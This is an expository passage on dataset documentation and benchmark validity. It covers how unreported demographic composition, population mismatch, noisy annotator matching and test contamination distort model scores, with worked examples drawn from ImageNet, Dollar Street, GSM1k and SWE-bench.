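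Information left out of a dataset is not always confidential. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists age and sex as unavailable for MIMIC-CXR, a collection of 377,110 chest X-rays from a Boston hospital. But *Retrieval-Grounded Multi-View Reasoning for Clinically Reliable Radiology Report Generation* (2026) gives both for 57,270 of the 60,547 patients in its sample (94.6%), and race or ethnicity for 79%, by matching the X-rays to MIMIC-IV, a separate set of patient records. Since researchers could already obtain this information, privacy does not excuse its absence from other papers that use MIMIC-CXR. The same paper reports that no breakdown is public for a second collection, from Indiana, so users of those images can only report that the information is unavailable.

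Privacy also doesn't explain why researchers removed or merged the racial categories in COMPAS, because those categories were already public. If competition organisers had left out age and sex to protect patients, one might expect them to report how they removed identifying details, but they did not do so for 40% of tasks.

The law helps to explain why religion and disability are absent from the 36 datasets. The European Union's data protection regulation restricts the use of sensitive data, including data on religion, ethnic origin and health, and US law limits the questions that employers can ask about disability. US mortgage lenders must collect data that help to detect discrimination, but they don't have to collect data on religion. The law doesn't explain missing information on age or sex. The EU regulation doesn't class either as sensitive, and medical researchers must already satisfy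 the rules on health data to use the scans.

*Gender and racial bias unveiled*, a review of clinical AI studies, has a table with figures for 70 US studies and for all studies worldwide. Subtracting the US studies from the worldwide total gives the rates elsewhere, which allows a rough comparison. The worldwide total in the table adds up to 396, although the review describes 390 studies.

| | United States | Elsewhere |
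|---|---|---|
| Gave race or ethnicity | 39 of 70 (56%) | 22 of 326 (7%) |
| Gave sex or gender | 54 of 70 (77%) | 218 of 326 (67%) |

The gap between US studies and others is large for race and much smaller for sex. Many health systems outside the United States do not routinely record race, so law and custom probably explain much of why studies there leave it out, but not why 44% of US studies omitted race or why a third of studies elsewhere omitted sex.

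Patient data can contain unreliable categories. *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (2026) mentions a chest X-ray from a patient with a recorded age of 238 and five others with ages from 118 to 124. It treats the first age as missing, puts the other five in the oldest age band, and explains this in two sentences. It also says that it treated every sex value other than male or female as missing, which removed some people from the comparison by sex.

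Race is harder to report because its categories vary between countries. The US government has classified people from the Middle East and North Africa as white, so "white" in an American dataset may include patients whom a European hospital would list separately. This makes datasets difficult to compare, which is a reason for papers to explain the categories and how staff assigned them.

The objection is strongest when the dataset never recorded the information. No column in the German Credit dataset reveals each applicant's sex, though many researchers believe that one does. Of the 22 papers in the review by Simson and colleagues that used the dataset, 10 reported extracting sex or gender from it. An invented composition is worse than none, so the correct entry in such cases is "not recorded".

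Papers probably omit participant details most often because they reuse existing data, though authors seldom state this reason. A team that downloads a dataset may have no way to learn the participants' age or country, as Septiandri and colleagues found when they wrote to the owners. The team can still report in one sentence that the source lacks the information, as some authors in the NeurIPS dataset track did when they disclosed that their data came from a single hospital. Dataset creators can do much more because they have the original records and need to count participants only once for all later users.

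## What a score means when the population is unstated

A benchmark score is an average over the benchmark's items, but anyone deciding whether to use a model wants the average over the target population. If the two have different proportions of each kind of item, the averages can differ widely, and the model that scores higher on the benchmark can perform worse in use. Readers can work out the difference only if the paper reports the benchmark's composition and the accuracy on each part.

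### The gap between the benchmark and the population

Suppose a company is choosing between two models for an app that names household objects for blind people. In the benchmark, 90% of the photographs come from richer homes and 10% from poorer ones. Of the photographs that the app's users will take, 60% will come from richer homes and 40% from poorer ones.

Let pᵢ be the share of group i in the benchmark, qᵢ its share in the population and rᵢ the model's accuracy on that group. The benchmark score is Σ pᵢrᵢ and the accuracy in the population is Σ qᵢrᵢ, so the gap between them is

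gap = Σ (pᵢ − qᵢ) rᵢ

| | Accuracy, richer homes | Accuracy, poorer homes | Benchmark score | Accuracy for users | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 95% | 70% | 92.5% | 85% | 7.5 points |
| Model B | 90% | 85% | 89.5% | 88% | 1.5 points |

Model A's gap is 0.3 × 95 − 0.3 × 70 = 7.5 points. A beats B by 3 points on the benchmark but loses by 3 points among the users. The two models tie when 75% of the photographs come from richer homes, so a company that knows all four group accuracies can choose between them by estimating whether its users' share is above or below 75%. It can't calculate that threshold from the two overall scores alone.

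A model that is equally accurate on every group has no gap, whatever the groups' shares. Otherwise, the gap is at most the share of the benchmark that would have to change group to match the population, times the difference between the model's best and worst group accuracy. For A, that limit is 30% of 25 points, or 7.5 points. So if authors report accuracies between 88% and 91% for every group, the overall score is within 3 points of the model's accuracy on any mix of those groups.

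The formula assumes that the benchmark's photographs from poorer homes are as hard as the ones users will take there. If professionals took the benchmark's photographs in good light, they may be easier. With r′ᵢ for the accuracy on the population's own items, the full gap is

gap = Σ (pᵢ − qᵢ) rᵢ + Σ qᵢ (rᵢ − r′ᵢ)

If A's accuracy on users' photographs from poorer homes were 60% instead of 70%, the second sum would add 0.4 × 10 = 4 points, for a total gap of 11.5. Reweighting the groups removes only the first sum.

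### What an error bar assumes

Suppose the benchmark has 10,000 photographs. The standard error of A's score is √(0.925 × 0.075 / 10,000), or about 0.26 percentage points, which gives a 95% confidence interval of 92.0% to 93.0%. A's accuracy for users is 85%, which is 28 standard errors below the score. With a million photographs in the same proportions, the standard error would shrink to 0.026 points, but the gap would still be 7.5 points.

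The interval is correct, but for a different population. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) explains that such intervals assume the questions are drawn at random from an unseen, infinite "super-population" of questions. For this benchmark, 90% of the photographs in that super-population come from richer homes. Researchers can calculate the interval without describing the super-population, so an error bar can make a score look more general than it is.

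How the items were drawn also affects the width of the interval. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about 588 passages, and a model that misunderstands a passage tends to get several questions wrong. Using scores from Anthropic's models, Miller calculated a standard error of 0.44 points when treating the questions as independent and 1.34 when allowing for the shared passages. The 9,622 questions therefore gave about as much information as 1,040 independent ones. On MGSM, which has 250 arithmetic problems, each in several languages, the standard error rose from 0.86 to 1.62. The wider interval is correct for claims about new passages or problems of the same kind.

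Miller also argues that a score usually means little by itself and makes sense mainly in comparison with other models' scores. He recommends comparing two models question by question, which cancels much of the chance variation because models tend to find the same questions hard. An error from the wrong proportions may not cancel. Even without the question-by-question method, A's lead of 3 points over B is more than seven standard errors, yet it has the wrong sign for the app's users. The error in the lead is

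Σ (pᵢ − qᵢ)(rᵢᴬ − rᵢᴮ) = 0.3 × 5 + 0.3 × 15 = 6 points

It would disappear if A led B by the same margin in both groups. Researchers have rebuilt benchmarks to test how often real rankings hold up on new data.

### Meng's identity

The gap formula works for known groups. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, gives an expression that needs no groups at all. Suppose the app's users take a million photographs in a year and the benchmark's 10,000 are among them. Give each of the million photographs two numbers: R, which is 1 if the photograph is in the benchmark and 0 if not, and G, which is 1 if the model names the object correctly and 0 if not. The difference between the benchmark score and the accuracy on all million photographs equals the covariance of R and G divided by f, the fraction of the population in the benchmark. Writing the covariance as a correlation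 times two standard deviations gives

error = ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ

Here ρ is the correlation between a photograph being in the benchmark and the model getting it right, and σ is the standard deviation of G across the population. The equation is exact for any method of selection, because it only rearranges the definition of the error.

For model A, f is 0.01, so the middle term is √99, or 9.95. With an accuracy of 85%, σ is √(0.85 × 0.15), or 0.357. An error of 0.075 therefore requires a correlation of

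ρ = 0.075 / (9.95 × 0.357) ≈ 0.021

Here, a correlation of 0.02 means that the benchmark contains 1.09% of the photographs that A gets right (9,250 of 850,000) and 0.5% of those it gets wrong (750 of 150,000). Most people would call that correlation negligible, but random selection from a population of a million would typically produce one of about 0.001.

Meng converts such correlations into an effective sample size, the number of randomly chosen items that would give an equally large error on average:

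effective size ≈ f / ((1 − f) ρ²)

The 10,000 photographs are about as informative as 23 random ones for model A and about 470 for model B, whose correlation is only 0.005. The same benchmark can therefore be a much better sample for judging one model than another, which agrees with Meng's view that data quality depends on the purpose and method of an analysis.

The larger the population, the smaller the correlation needed to cause the same error. If users took 100 million photographs and the benchmark still had 10,000, a correlation of 0.002 would produce A's 7.5-point gap. For the 2016 US presidential election, Meng used a large survey to estimate a correlation of about −0.005 between supporting Donald Trump and reporting it. With that correlation, answers from 1% of eligible voters, about 2.3 million people, would estimate Trump's share no better than a random sample of about 400. Bigger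 samples also produce narrower intervals around the wrong value, which Meng summarises as "the more the data, the surer we fool ourselves". *No Free Delivery Service* (2024), a paper on the limits of passively collected data in machine learning, likewise concludes that adding data is a very inefficient way to fix poor sampling.

Nobody can calculate ρ from the benchmark alone, since R is 1 for every item in it. Pollsters can calculate it after an election, when they know the true result. The company could get similar information by drawing 400 of its users' photographs at random and labelling them. A's accuracy on these would be about 85%, give or take 3.5 points, which would rule out 92.5%.

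The identity is also limited to errors from selection. It assumes that the recorded outcomes are right, so wrong labels in a benchmark would add a further error. *Big data, big problems* (2021) raises a similar objection to using the identity to criticise two large surveys that overestimated COVID-19 vaccination in the United States. It adds that the correlation doesn't show whether a survey is suitable for tracking trends. A benchmark with the wrong proportions might likewise still show that models are improving if its errors for old and new models are similar, but its errors for A and B are not.

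### Photographs from richer and poorer homes

Researchers have measured differences like the one between the two groups of homes. *Does Object Recognition Work for Everyone?* (DeVries, Misra and colleagues, 2019) tested five commercial image-recognition services and one publicly documented model on Dollar Street, a collection of photographs of everyday objects from 264 homes in 54 countries. It excluded subjective categories such as "most loved item", leaving 117 categories. An answer counted as correct if human annotators judged that any of the system's first five labels matched the object.

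Average accuracy was about 10% lower for households with incomes under $50 a month than for those with incomes over $3,500. (The paper's introduction says the "error rate" was lower, but the results show lower accuracy.) Accuracy was also about 15 percentage points higher on photographs from the United States than on those from Somalia or Burkina Faso. In a benchmark with only those two groups, over-representing American photographs by 10 percentage points would inflate the score by about 1.5 points, according to the gap formula.

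DeVries and colleagues attribute the differences mainly to the objects' appearance and surroundings. Dish soap looks different from one country to another, and many toothbrushes are not kept in a bathroom. The researchers also blame the shortage of African and Asian scenes in standard image datasets. *Pinpointing Why Object Recognition Performance Degrades Across Income Levels and Geographies* (2023) identifies roofs, ceilings and diapers as the objects that differ most between low-income and high-income homes. Diapers differ mainly in colour, shape and texture.

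Better models did not remove the problem. Richards, Kirichenko and colleagues (2023), in *Does Progress On Object Recognition Benchmarks Improve Real-World Generalization?*, tested 98 models on Dollar Street and on GeoDE, another collection of photos of household objects from around the world. The best CLIP model, a type trained on images with captions, was more accurate on Europe, the best region, than on Africa, the worst, by 17.0 points on Dollar Street and 6.5 points on GeoDE. For older models called ResNets, the average gaps were 14.5 and 5.0 points.

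On Dollar Street, the accuracy gap between European and African photographs more than tripled from the weakest models to the best, because accuracy rose almost twice as fast on the European ones. For each point gained on ImageNet, the standard benchmark for object recognition, models gained about 0.53 points on Dollar Street but an average of 1.44 points on three tests with drawings or unusual poses and backgrounds. On GeoDE, however, accuracy rose at similar rates across regions. Retraining only the last layer of a model on more representative photographs reduced the regional gaps on both datasets by more than two thirds, so a good part of the problem comes from the data.

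Some of the measured difference may come from labels. Dollar Street's creators sometimes labelled an object by its use, so a photograph labelled "refrigerator" may show a clay pot. In *Culture Affordance Atlas*, Nwatu, Bai and colleagues (2025) used a language model to compare the labels with the photographed objects and found an average mismatch of about 38%. They then searched the collection by an object's function, such as "an object that provides a place to sleep", instead of its name. For the typical category, this narrowed the difference between high-income and low-income homes by 6 percentage points with CLIP and by 11 with a newer model, but it also lowered overall retrieval accuracy. Adding the function to the name worked better for poorer homes, with small losses for richer ones.

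The size of the geographic effect depends on the task, so authors can't reuse a correction from another benchmark. *STAMP* (2026), which presents a method for predicting how well vision models will perform on unfamiliar data, reports that the models its method favors gain more accuracy on Dollar Street's higher-income homes than on its lower-income ones. *MultiGlobeQA* (2026) tested nine recent language models on text questions about geography. In one setting, eight of the nine were more accurate on high-income regions, with differences from −0.2 to +5.8 points. When the models retrieved facts from a database, the differences ran from −8.6 to +8.6 with no consistent direction. The supporting passages for high-income regions were also typically 1.4 times as long, so the test can't separate familiarity with a region from the amount of evidence supplied. *GeoBiaset* (2026) cites work on guessing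 where a photograph was taken, with differences of up to 42% between the best and worst regions.

### Income models moved between states

Predictions about people can also go wrong because the link between a person's characteristics and the outcome may change from place to place. In *Retiring Adult*, Ding, Hardt and colleagues (2021) trained a model on US Census Bureau data from one state to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, then tested it on the other 49 states. Accuracy could rise or fall, by amounts that varied considerably between states.

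Their measure of fairness, the difference between White and Black people in the share predicted to earn more than $50,000, also changed between states. Ding and colleagues could remove the difference in one state by setting separate cut-offs for the two groups, but the same cut-offs often failed to remove it elsewhere. The adjustment reduced accuracy by less than 1% in some states and nearly 5% in others. Results were much steadier over time. A national model trained on 2014 data lost a little accuracy by 2018, while its fairness measure hardly changed. A paper that says only "US census data" therefore leaves out the state, which matters more here than the year.

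UCI Adult, the older dataset that Ding and colleagues wanted to replace, shows how a group's accuracy can mislead. More than 300 papers on fairness had used it, although its documentation gave the source only as the "1994 Census database", which could mean several surveys. A simple model trained on it to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 is right for 85% of people overall, 91.4% of Black people and 92.7% of women. But about 89% of American women earned less than $50,000 in 1994, so a program that answered "below $50,000" for every woman would have been right about 89% of the time. The model's higher accuracy for women therefore doesn't necessarily mean that it serves them better, and the comparison between groups could look quite different with a lower income threshold.

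Reweighting helps only partly when a model moves between states. *Not all distributional shifts are equal* (2024) tests methods that predict a set of possible answers, meant to contain the true one 80% of the time. After a move from New York to South Dakota, the ordinary method fell short of 80%. Reweighting for the different mix of people helped but did not reach 80%, because the relationship between people's characteristics and their income had also changed. That change is the second sum in the full gap formula. *Augmented Inverse Hybrid Weighting* (2026) reports that newer methods for estimating a state's share of high earners from other states' data can also produce intervals that miss the true value too often for California, New York and Tennessee.

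The best training sample also depends on the target population. The Californian models that did best in California were not the best elsewhere. Similarly, *Predicting data value before collection* (2025) found that models trained on any one of five large states predicted incomes across the whole country poorly. Equal samples from all five did better, and samples chosen for the national target did better still, but researchers can choose samples this way only after they have named the target.

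### Tests built to find failures

Some benchmark designers have good reasons not to mirror a population. A test that has to find failures before release must cover the range of conditions a model may face. Bergman and colleagues give the example of a model that reads street signs in the United States, Indonesia, Japan and the United Kingdom. However much traffic each country has, developers need enough signs of every type from each one, in towns and the countryside and in different light, because misreading a rare sign may cause a crash.

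Other test sets, including ImageNet-A as Richards and colleagues describe it, consist of photographs chosen because they fooled a particular model. An accuracy of 60% on such a test would not mean that a model gets 40% of ordinary photographs wrong. The test's difficulty also depends on which model was used to choose the photographs. One CLIP model scored 77.1% on ImageNet-A and 76.2% on ImageNet, so photographs that had fooled another model were no harder for it than the standard test.

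Ordinary benchmarks can also have deliberately unnatural proportions. The textbook chapter *Datasets* notes that 118 of the 1,000 categories in the standard ImageNet benchmark are dog breeds and only three are kinds of people: groom, baseball player and scuba diver. Researchers at the time wanted to get better at telling many similar categories apart, and dogs served that purpose. MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, mixes the handwriting of Census Bureau employees and high-school students, which had been in separate training and test sets. It was made to compare methods of recognising digits, and a mixture was good enough for that.

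The argument protects some claims and leaves others exposed. For the two models in the app example, the claims would be as follows.

| Claim | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Model A mislabels some photographs of soap from poorer homes | One confirmed error |
| A scores higher than B on this benchmark | The same items and scoring for both models |
| A names 70% of objects correctly in poorer homes | A fair sample of photographs from poorer homes |
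| A names 92.5% of objects correctly for the app's users | A fair sample within each group, and the users' shares of the groups |
| A is the better model for the app's users | The same, unless one model leads in every group |

The first two claims don't need a target population, so authors who make only these claims have no reason to match their items to one. They still need to describe how they chose the items, because a search aimed at A's weaknesses would make B look better. Ding and colleagues similarly offer their census data for comparing methods, not for measuring inequality in American society.

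Buyers and journalists usually want the last two claims, and a failure-finding test can support them without being changed. Its paper can report the accuracy and the number of items for each group, and users can then weight each accuracy by that group's share of their own population. In the app example, four accuracies are enough to show that B is the better choice. If the benchmark's 10,000 photographs include 1,000 from poorer homes, A's 70% accuracy on those has a margin of error of about 2.8 points, small enough to establish that B's 85% is better.

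## Rebuilding a test set from its published description

When a paper reports accuracy by group, readers can adjust the score to their own population, but only for the groups reported. A broader check is to collect new items by the benchmark's own rule and test the same models on them. If the original score describes a population and not just one set of items, the new score should be nearly the same.

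Rebuilding a test set from its description differs from rerunning the original code. *An Audit of Machine Learning Experiments on Software Defect Prediction* (Destefanis, Yousefi and colleagues, 2026) defines **reproducibility** as getting the same results from the same data and procedures, and **replicability** as getting consistent results across studies, which may use different samples. A team needs the data files and the program to reproduce a result, but the source, the selection rule and every filter to draw a new sample. For example, a second team rebuilding the Portuguese hate-speech test would have to know that the first team removed reposts. If it kept them, its sample would contain more copies of popular posts, which alone could explain a change in the score.

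Wu and colleagues found that some authors in the NeurIPS dataset track leave such filters out. Famous datasets have the same problem. According to *Datasets*, nobody had a record of exactly how the creators of MNIST derived their handwritten digits from an older government collection. In 2019 Chhavi Yadav and Léon Bottou reconstructed the procedure by matching images from the two collections. This was possible only because the older collection still existed.

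### A second test set for ImageNet

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, rebuilt the test sets of ImageNet and CIFAR-10, a smaller image benchmark. They chose these two partly because the creators had documented their methods carefully. For ImageNet, they worked in four steps:

1. They searched the photo site Flickr, the original source, for images uploaded in a similar period.
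2. They paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to look at grids of 48 images and pick those showing a given object. At least ten workers saw each image, and the grids included some original ImageNet images.
3. They calculated each image's **selection frequency**, the share of workers who picked it.
4. For each of the 1,000 categories, they drew ten new images with the same spread of selection frequencies as the originals. If 40% of the original goldfish images had a frequency between 0.6 and 0.8, four of the ten new ones came from that band.

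They then removed wrongly labelled images by hand. On the resulting 10,000 images, models were 11 to 14 percentage points less accurate than on the original test set. The best model fell from 82.9% to 72.2%. Sampling error for a set of that size is about one point in either direction. On a rebuilt CIFAR-10 test set, the drops ranged from 3 to 15 points.

Researchers had tuned models on the same test images for nearly ten years, so the models may have overfitted, meaning they had come to suit those particular images. If overfitting explained the drop in accuracy, recent models should have lost the most, because the most tuning had gone into them, but they lost slightly less than older ones. Each extra point of accuracy on the original ImageNet test came with about 1.1 extra points on the new one. Recht and colleagues therefore attribute most of the drop to harder images, though they acknowledge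 that their method would miss overfitting that inflated every model's score equally.

They also built two further test sets from the same pool of Flickr images, using different cut-offs for selection frequency.

| Rule for choosing new images | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Match the original distribution | 0.73 | −11.8 points |
| At least 0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 points |
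| The ten highest in each category | 0.93 | +2.1 points |

All three sets contain correctly labelled photographs from one source, yet average accuracy differs by 14 points between them. "Flickr photographs of 1,000 kinds of object" therefore describes the population too loosely to predict a score, because it does not specify how recognisable the objects must be. The original rule required a "convincing majority" of annotators to select an image but did not specify a cut-off.

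### Bias from noisy matching

The first row of the table is puzzling because the original images had an average selection frequency of 0.71, slightly below that of the new ones. In *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) traced most of the loss to the matching step.

Asking ten workers gives only a rough estimate of how recognisable an image is. Suppose there are two kinds of image, hard ones that 60% of all workers would pick and easy ones that 90% would pick. The raw Flickr pool has 9,000 hard and 1,000 easy images, while ImageNet, which its creators had already filtered, has 1,000 hard and 9,000 easy. Exactly eight of ten workers would pick a hard image 12% of the time and an easy one 19% of the time, which gives about 1,090 hard and 190 easy images from the pool, against 120 hard and 1,740 easy ones from ImageNet. Both groups have a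 measured selection frequency of 0.8, but their true averages are about 0.65 and 0.88. Matching pool images to ImageNet images by measured frequency therefore makes the new test set harder, even though the workers' errors are random.

More workers per image reduce the bias but never remove it. In a simple model by Engstrom and colleagues, the rebuilt set behaves like a mixture in which the share of images resembling the unfiltered pool is

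(α + β) / (n + α + β)

where n is the number of workers per image, and α and β describe how true selection frequencies are spread in the pool. With α = β = 2, that share is 29% for ten workers and 9% for 40.

Engstrom and colleagues showed each image to 40 new workers. The original images now averaged 85.2% and the new ones 80.7%, so the new set, which had appeared to be 2 points higher, was nearly 5 points lower. The team then estimated how models would have done if the two sets had truly matched.

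| Method | Remaining loss of accuracy |
|---|---|
| No correction | 11.7 points |
| Reweighting by the 40 workers' readings | 5.7 points |
| The same, with a standard correction for small numbers of workers (the jackknife) | 4.6 points |
| A statistical model of the true selection frequencies | 3.6 points, give or take 1.5 |

The new workers had better approval records and higher pay than the 2019 workers, which might have affected the comparison. But the bias also appeared in the 2019 data. When Engstrom and colleagues repeated the matching with five of the original workers per image instead of ten, the loss grew from 12 to 14 points. This makes the mechanism convincing, but the exact figure of 3.6 depends on the statistical model.

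They could not determine how much each of several possible causes contributed to the remaining points. Some workers select more images than others regardless of what they are shown, which adds noise that the model leaves out. Workers' standards may also have changed over the years, so the original images may have passed two different screenings and the new ones only one. Real differences between the photographs and some overfitting are other possible causes. After the correction, each point gained on the original test corresponded to 1.01 points on the new one, give or take 0.09. The advantage of newer models is therefore no longer clear, but there is still no sign that they overfitted more than older ones.

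Anyone rebuilding a filtered dataset needs to know the cut-off, how many people judged each item, and how those people were recruited. Few authors would consider the number of annotators part of describing their population.

### New problems for GSM8K

Language models add another difficulty because their training data may include the test itself. In 2021, OpenAI published GSM8K, a set of about 8,500 arithmetic word problems. Zhang, Da and colleagues built a private counterpart, GSM1k, for *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024).

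*A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* describes how GSM1k was built to resemble GSM8K. Paid writers wrote the problems without using language models. Each writer saw three GSM8K problems with a given number of solution steps and wrote a new one of similar difficulty. The requested numbers of steps followed GSM8K's distribution. A second person then solved each of the 2,108 problems without seeing the answer, and the team discarded those where the two answers disagreed, leaving 1,419. A quality audit reduced these to 1,375. The team then dropped problems until the distribution of answer sizes matched GSM8K's, leaving 1,205.

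They checked the match in three ways:

- People shown four GSM8K problems and one new one picked out the newcomer 21.8% of the time, against 20% for guessing.
- Fourteen people solved an average of 4.07 GSM8K problems in 15 minutes and 4.36 of the new ones.
- Two models trained only on data from before 2021, and therefore without GSM8K, scored about the same on both.

The second check involved only 14 people, and given the spread that Zhang, Da and colleagues report, the new problems could plausibly have been about 10% slower to solve than the old ones. Still, all three checks agree, and the filter for disagreements probably removed some difficult problems along with the faulty ones.

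The worst models scored 8% lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K. Most versions of Phi and Mistral, two families of smaller models, did worse on the new problems, while the leading models of the time did about equally well on both. Phi-2 scored 6% lower but still solved more than half of the new problems, so it had learned some arithmetic, and perhaps also some of the test problems.

To look for memorisation, the team measured how readily each model would generate the text of GSM8K. Models that did so more readily tended to lose more accuracy, but the link was loose. The paper's abstract gives 0.36 as a squared correlation and its analysis gives 0.36 as the correlation itself, so this measure accounts for between an eighth and a third of the differences between models. The Llemma models, for example, had a few GSM8K problems in their training data but lost almost nothing, and one of the models that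 lost most showed little sign of having been trained on the text. Its developers may have trained it on similar problems, or chosen the version that scored best on GSM8K. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) likewise concludes that the experiment does not separate exposure to the test from other explanations.

### Memorised tasks or a changed population

In *SWE-bench Goes Live!*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2025) used much the same rule as SWE-bench to collect 1,319 coding tasks from problem reports filed between January 2024 and April 2025. An agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 19.25% of them. With identical settings, it solved 43.20% of SWE-bench Verified, a human-screened subset of 500 original tasks. The team suspects that models have overfitted to the older benchmark.

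At least three other things changed along with the dates. One was that the new tasks had no human screening, so more of them may be faulty or impossible. When reviewers for *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) checked all 731 public tasks of another SWE-bench successor, they repaired 391 and discarded 89.

The number of source projects also grew from 12 to 93. To qualify, a project needed, among other things, more than 1,000 stars (users' bookmarks on GitHub), more than 200 forks (copies made by other developers) and an open-source licence. An automated agent then had to get the software running.

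The mix of projects changed too. Zhang, He and colleagues report that the agent solved about 23% of the 216 tasks from projects already in SWE-bench and 19% of the rest, which they see as a sign of overfitting to the old projects. With so few tasks, that difference could easily be due to chance. The 216 tasks also don't resemble the original benchmark, since 142 of them come from Matplotlib and Pylint and none come from Django, which supplied 37% of SWE-bench. The agent's success also depended heavily on the size of the fix. It solved 48% of tasks that changed under five lines in one file, but below 10% of those that changed more than 100 lines. By the gap formula, a different mix of small and large fixes would change the score even if the model had memorised nothing.

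The clearest way to isolate the effect of memory is to keep the tasks and change their appearance. In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) disguised the projects in SWE-bench Verified without changing what the code does. They reworded the problem reports, renamed files and functions, reordered the code within files and rewrote the parts near the bug. A class called "QuerySet", for example, might become "LedgerSuite". The share of tasks solved fell by 6.0 to 14.4 percentage points across four models.

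To test whether disguised code is simply harder to work with, Chen and colleagues applied the same changes to tasks from *SWE-rebench* (2025), a benchmark that records when each problem report appeared, and used only reports filed after the models' release. The models took more steps but solved as many tasks as before. This is good evidence that familiarity inflated the scores on the older benchmark. Zhang, He and colleagues tested different models, so one can't subtract the 6 to 14 points from the 24-point difference and attribute the rest to a change of population.

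Other tests for memorisation lack such a control. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports drops of 13.3 and 15.8 points on 89 coding tasks after changes to their requirements or starting code, but the changes may have made some tasks harder. *From Small to Large* (2026) found that 12 models were 7.4 points more accurate on medical questions whose text they could reconstruct, and that the gap was 14.5 points without the answer choices. Common questions may be easier both to reconstruct and to answer, so part of the gap may not be due to having seen the test.

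Comparing scores before and after a model's training cutoff can also mislead. *Test of Time* (2025) made two kinds of question from the same scientific papers. Accuracy fell after the cutoff on fill-in-the-blank questions that used the papers' own words, but not on questions that a language model wrote from the papers. A steady score across the cutoff is therefore weak evidence that the model never saw the source.

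### Rankings when scores fall

A common defence of imperfect benchmarks is that they still put models in the right order. The ImageNet rebuild supports it. Among eight models that Recht and colleagues list, those originally ranked 21st, 30th, 64th and 65th kept their places and two others moved by one. Recht and colleagues offer a simple model of how this could happen. Each image has a difficulty, each model has a skill s, and the model's accuracy is

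Φ((s − μ) / √(σ² + 1))

where μ and σ are the mean and spread of the difficulties, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a share between 0 and 1. With μ = 0 and σ = 1, models with skills of 1.5 and 1.0 score 86% and 76%. If the new images are harder by 0.5, the scores fall to 76% and 64%, but the order stays the same. Any change in difficulty has this effect, because the more skilled model always scores higher.

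Work in 2019 by Horia Mania, Moritz Hardt (a co-author of *Datasets*) and others suggested that reusing a test set does less harm when models resemble one another. In 2024 Olawale Salaudeen and Hardt built ImageNot, a dataset on the scale of ImageNet but deliberately different in other ways. Well-known model designs, trained anew on ImageNot, ranked in the same order as on ImageNet. This strongly supports using ImageNet to compare designs, but it is weaker evidence about finished models applied to a new population without retraining.

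Studies of language models partly support the claim that new versions of a test preserve the ranking of models. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) found that rewording benchmark questions changed accuracy but largely preserved the order of models. *YourBench* (2025) automatically rebuilt seven subjects of MMLU, a broad knowledge test, from Wikipedia articles. It concludes that the new questions capture models' relative abilities, but the correlation between old and new scores was only 0.38 across 56 model-subject pairs. A correlation that low would make rankings within a single subject unreliable.

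The defence fails when models have similar scores. The ImageNet models in first and fourth place were 0.4 points apart on the original test set but tied at 72.2% on the new images. On the rebuilt coding tasks, one agent program did better with Claude 3.7 Sonnet than with GPT-4.1 on a subset of 300 tasks (17.67% against 16.33%) but worse on the full set (17.13% against 18.57%).

It also fails when memorisation differs between models. If one model loses 8 points on new arithmetic problems and another loses none, a 5-point lead for the first on GSM8K becomes a 3-point deficit. The single-skill formula leaves out such cases. It also leaves out models with different strengths, like the two for naming household objects, whose order reversed when the mix of homes changed. Fairness rankings are even less stable, as Simson and colleagues found when they prepared one bank dataset in seven ways.

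Even a perfect ranking of models doesn't provide their error rates, which a hospital, for example, needs to decide whether a model makes few enough errors to use.

### What software researchers report

The same questions about rerunning and rebuilding arise in software research that uses machine learning, and two 2026 studies examine papers in that field. Destefanis and colleagues audited experiments that predict which parts of a program are likely to contain bugs. They searched the Scopus database for papers from 2019 to 2023 and found 7,375 records. They checked each year's records in random order until they had about 20 suitable papers for that year. In total, they checked 469 records and selected 101 papers. They estimate that the full literature has about 1,585 such papers.

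The auditors checked each paper for nine kinds of problem in design or reporting and found 427 problems, a median of four per paper. Only one paper had none. Almost half of the papers gave too little information for others to rerun the experiment easily. To assess this, the auditors scored 27 yes-or-no items, such as whether others can identify and obtain the data and analysis tools.

These results mostly concern rerunning experiments. All the papers reused existing data, so the auditors simplified the items on raw data collection. A paper could probably score well by linking to a file of bug records, even if it didn't explain why those software projects were included. A reader would need that explanation to assemble a comparable set.

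The audit itself would be fairly easy to repeat on a new sample, because it gives the search terms, the date of the search, the exclusion rules and the number of papers removed. Taking about 20 articles from each year gives those from years with fewer papers a better chance of selection, so Destefanis and colleagues are wrong to write that every article had an equal chance. Overall percentages would need weighting by year, though this matters only if practice changed much over the period.

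In *Modeling Sampling Workflows for Code Repositories*, Lefeuvre, Combemale and colleagues (2026) examined how researchers select projects. Of the 65 papers they read from MSR, a conference on mining software repositories, 35 (54%) sampled code repositories. They cite an earlier review by Vidoni in which about 37% of papers did not address how they had selected their repositories. They also cite Baltes and Ralph, who found in 2020 that software researchers often call samples "representative", "diverse" or "real-world" but rarely offer evidence.

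Such samples are hard to rebuild partly because they are drawn in several steps. Lefeuvre and colleagues imagine a team that starts from a public archive, keeps active projects, splits them into those with fewer than five contributors and the rest, and draws 10,000 at random from each group. Either the archive or the list of active projects could count as the sampling frame. Their example also defines "active" inconsistently, first as having a commit (a recorded change to the code) after 1 January 2023 and later as having one in the last six months. Someone rebuilding the sample would get different projects depending on which definition they used.

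Their remedy is a small programming language in which researchers write each filter and random draw as a command. The program runs the selection and calculates, for instance, how closely the sample's distribution of project sizes matches that of the set it came from. The language could express the sampling strategies that the MSR papers described. If researchers published such a script, others could rerun the exact selection rule on a later copy of the archive.

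However, the calculations cover only the archive, which does not include private company code. Researchers who want their conclusions to cover that code still have to argue that public projects are similar enough to it.
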